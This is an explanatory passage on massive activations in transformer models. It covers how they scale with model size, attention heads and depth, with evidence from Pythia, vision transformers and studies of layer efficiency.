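Within a single model family, massive activations do tend to grow with model size. Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues studied nine Pythia models in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025). The ratio of the largest activation to the median was 83 in the model with 14 million parameters, 2,350 in the one with 1.4 billion and 3,200 in the one with 12 billion. It rose steeply up to about one billion parameters, levelled off, then rose again above six billion. Middle layers had the largest values, and untrained models had no massive activations.

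Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues also tried to predict each layer's long-run ratio from the model's design. The best predictor was the number of attention heads per dimension, with fewer heads giving higher ratios. The second-best was the layer's position multiplied by the total number of layers. This suggests some role for depth, but the product mixes layer position with network depth. The Pythia models also grow in several ways at once, as the researchers acknowledge, so the comparison can't separate the effect of extra layers from that of extra width.

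The result for attention heads has better support. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues divided the same total attention capacity among 32 heads instead of 512, the largest activation rose from 1,205 to 3,818.

Depth alone isn't enough to produce massive activations in vision transformers. Sun and colleagues examined three models that each had 24 layers and 1,024 dimensions but were trained differently. CLIP and DINOv2 had massive activations, while MAE had none. In CLIP and DINOv2, they appeared only in the later layers, unlike in language models.

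None of these studies varies only the number of layers. The experiments on seven-billion-parameter models changed the normalisation, attention heads, training data and much else, but kept the same depth. A direct test would train models that differ only in depth, then compare the number and size of their massive activations and the effects of setting those activations to zero or to their averages.

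### What the later layers add

Whether extra layers could concentrate a model's reliance also depends on what those layers do. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) intervened on the layers of trained language models and found that the second half do not build further on intermediate results from earlier layers. It also fitted linear maps between the layers of models with different depths and found that layers at the same relative position matched best, so layer 10 of 20 would correspond most closely to layer 20 of 40. The paper concludes that a deeper model spreads the same type of computation over more layers.

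Massive activations could contribute to this at the few tokens that have them. At those tokens, every middle layer receives nearly the same input after normalisation, so it gets little new information from earlier layers. This can't directly explain what happens at ordinary tokens, where the residual stream has no such values.

Extra layers can still improve a model. In the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), a language model with 36 layers was consistently better than a wider one with nine, although each had 1.01 billion parameters excluding embeddings. The report doesn't establish at what depth the benefit stops or measure massive activations, but a pair of models like this would be a good place to look for them.
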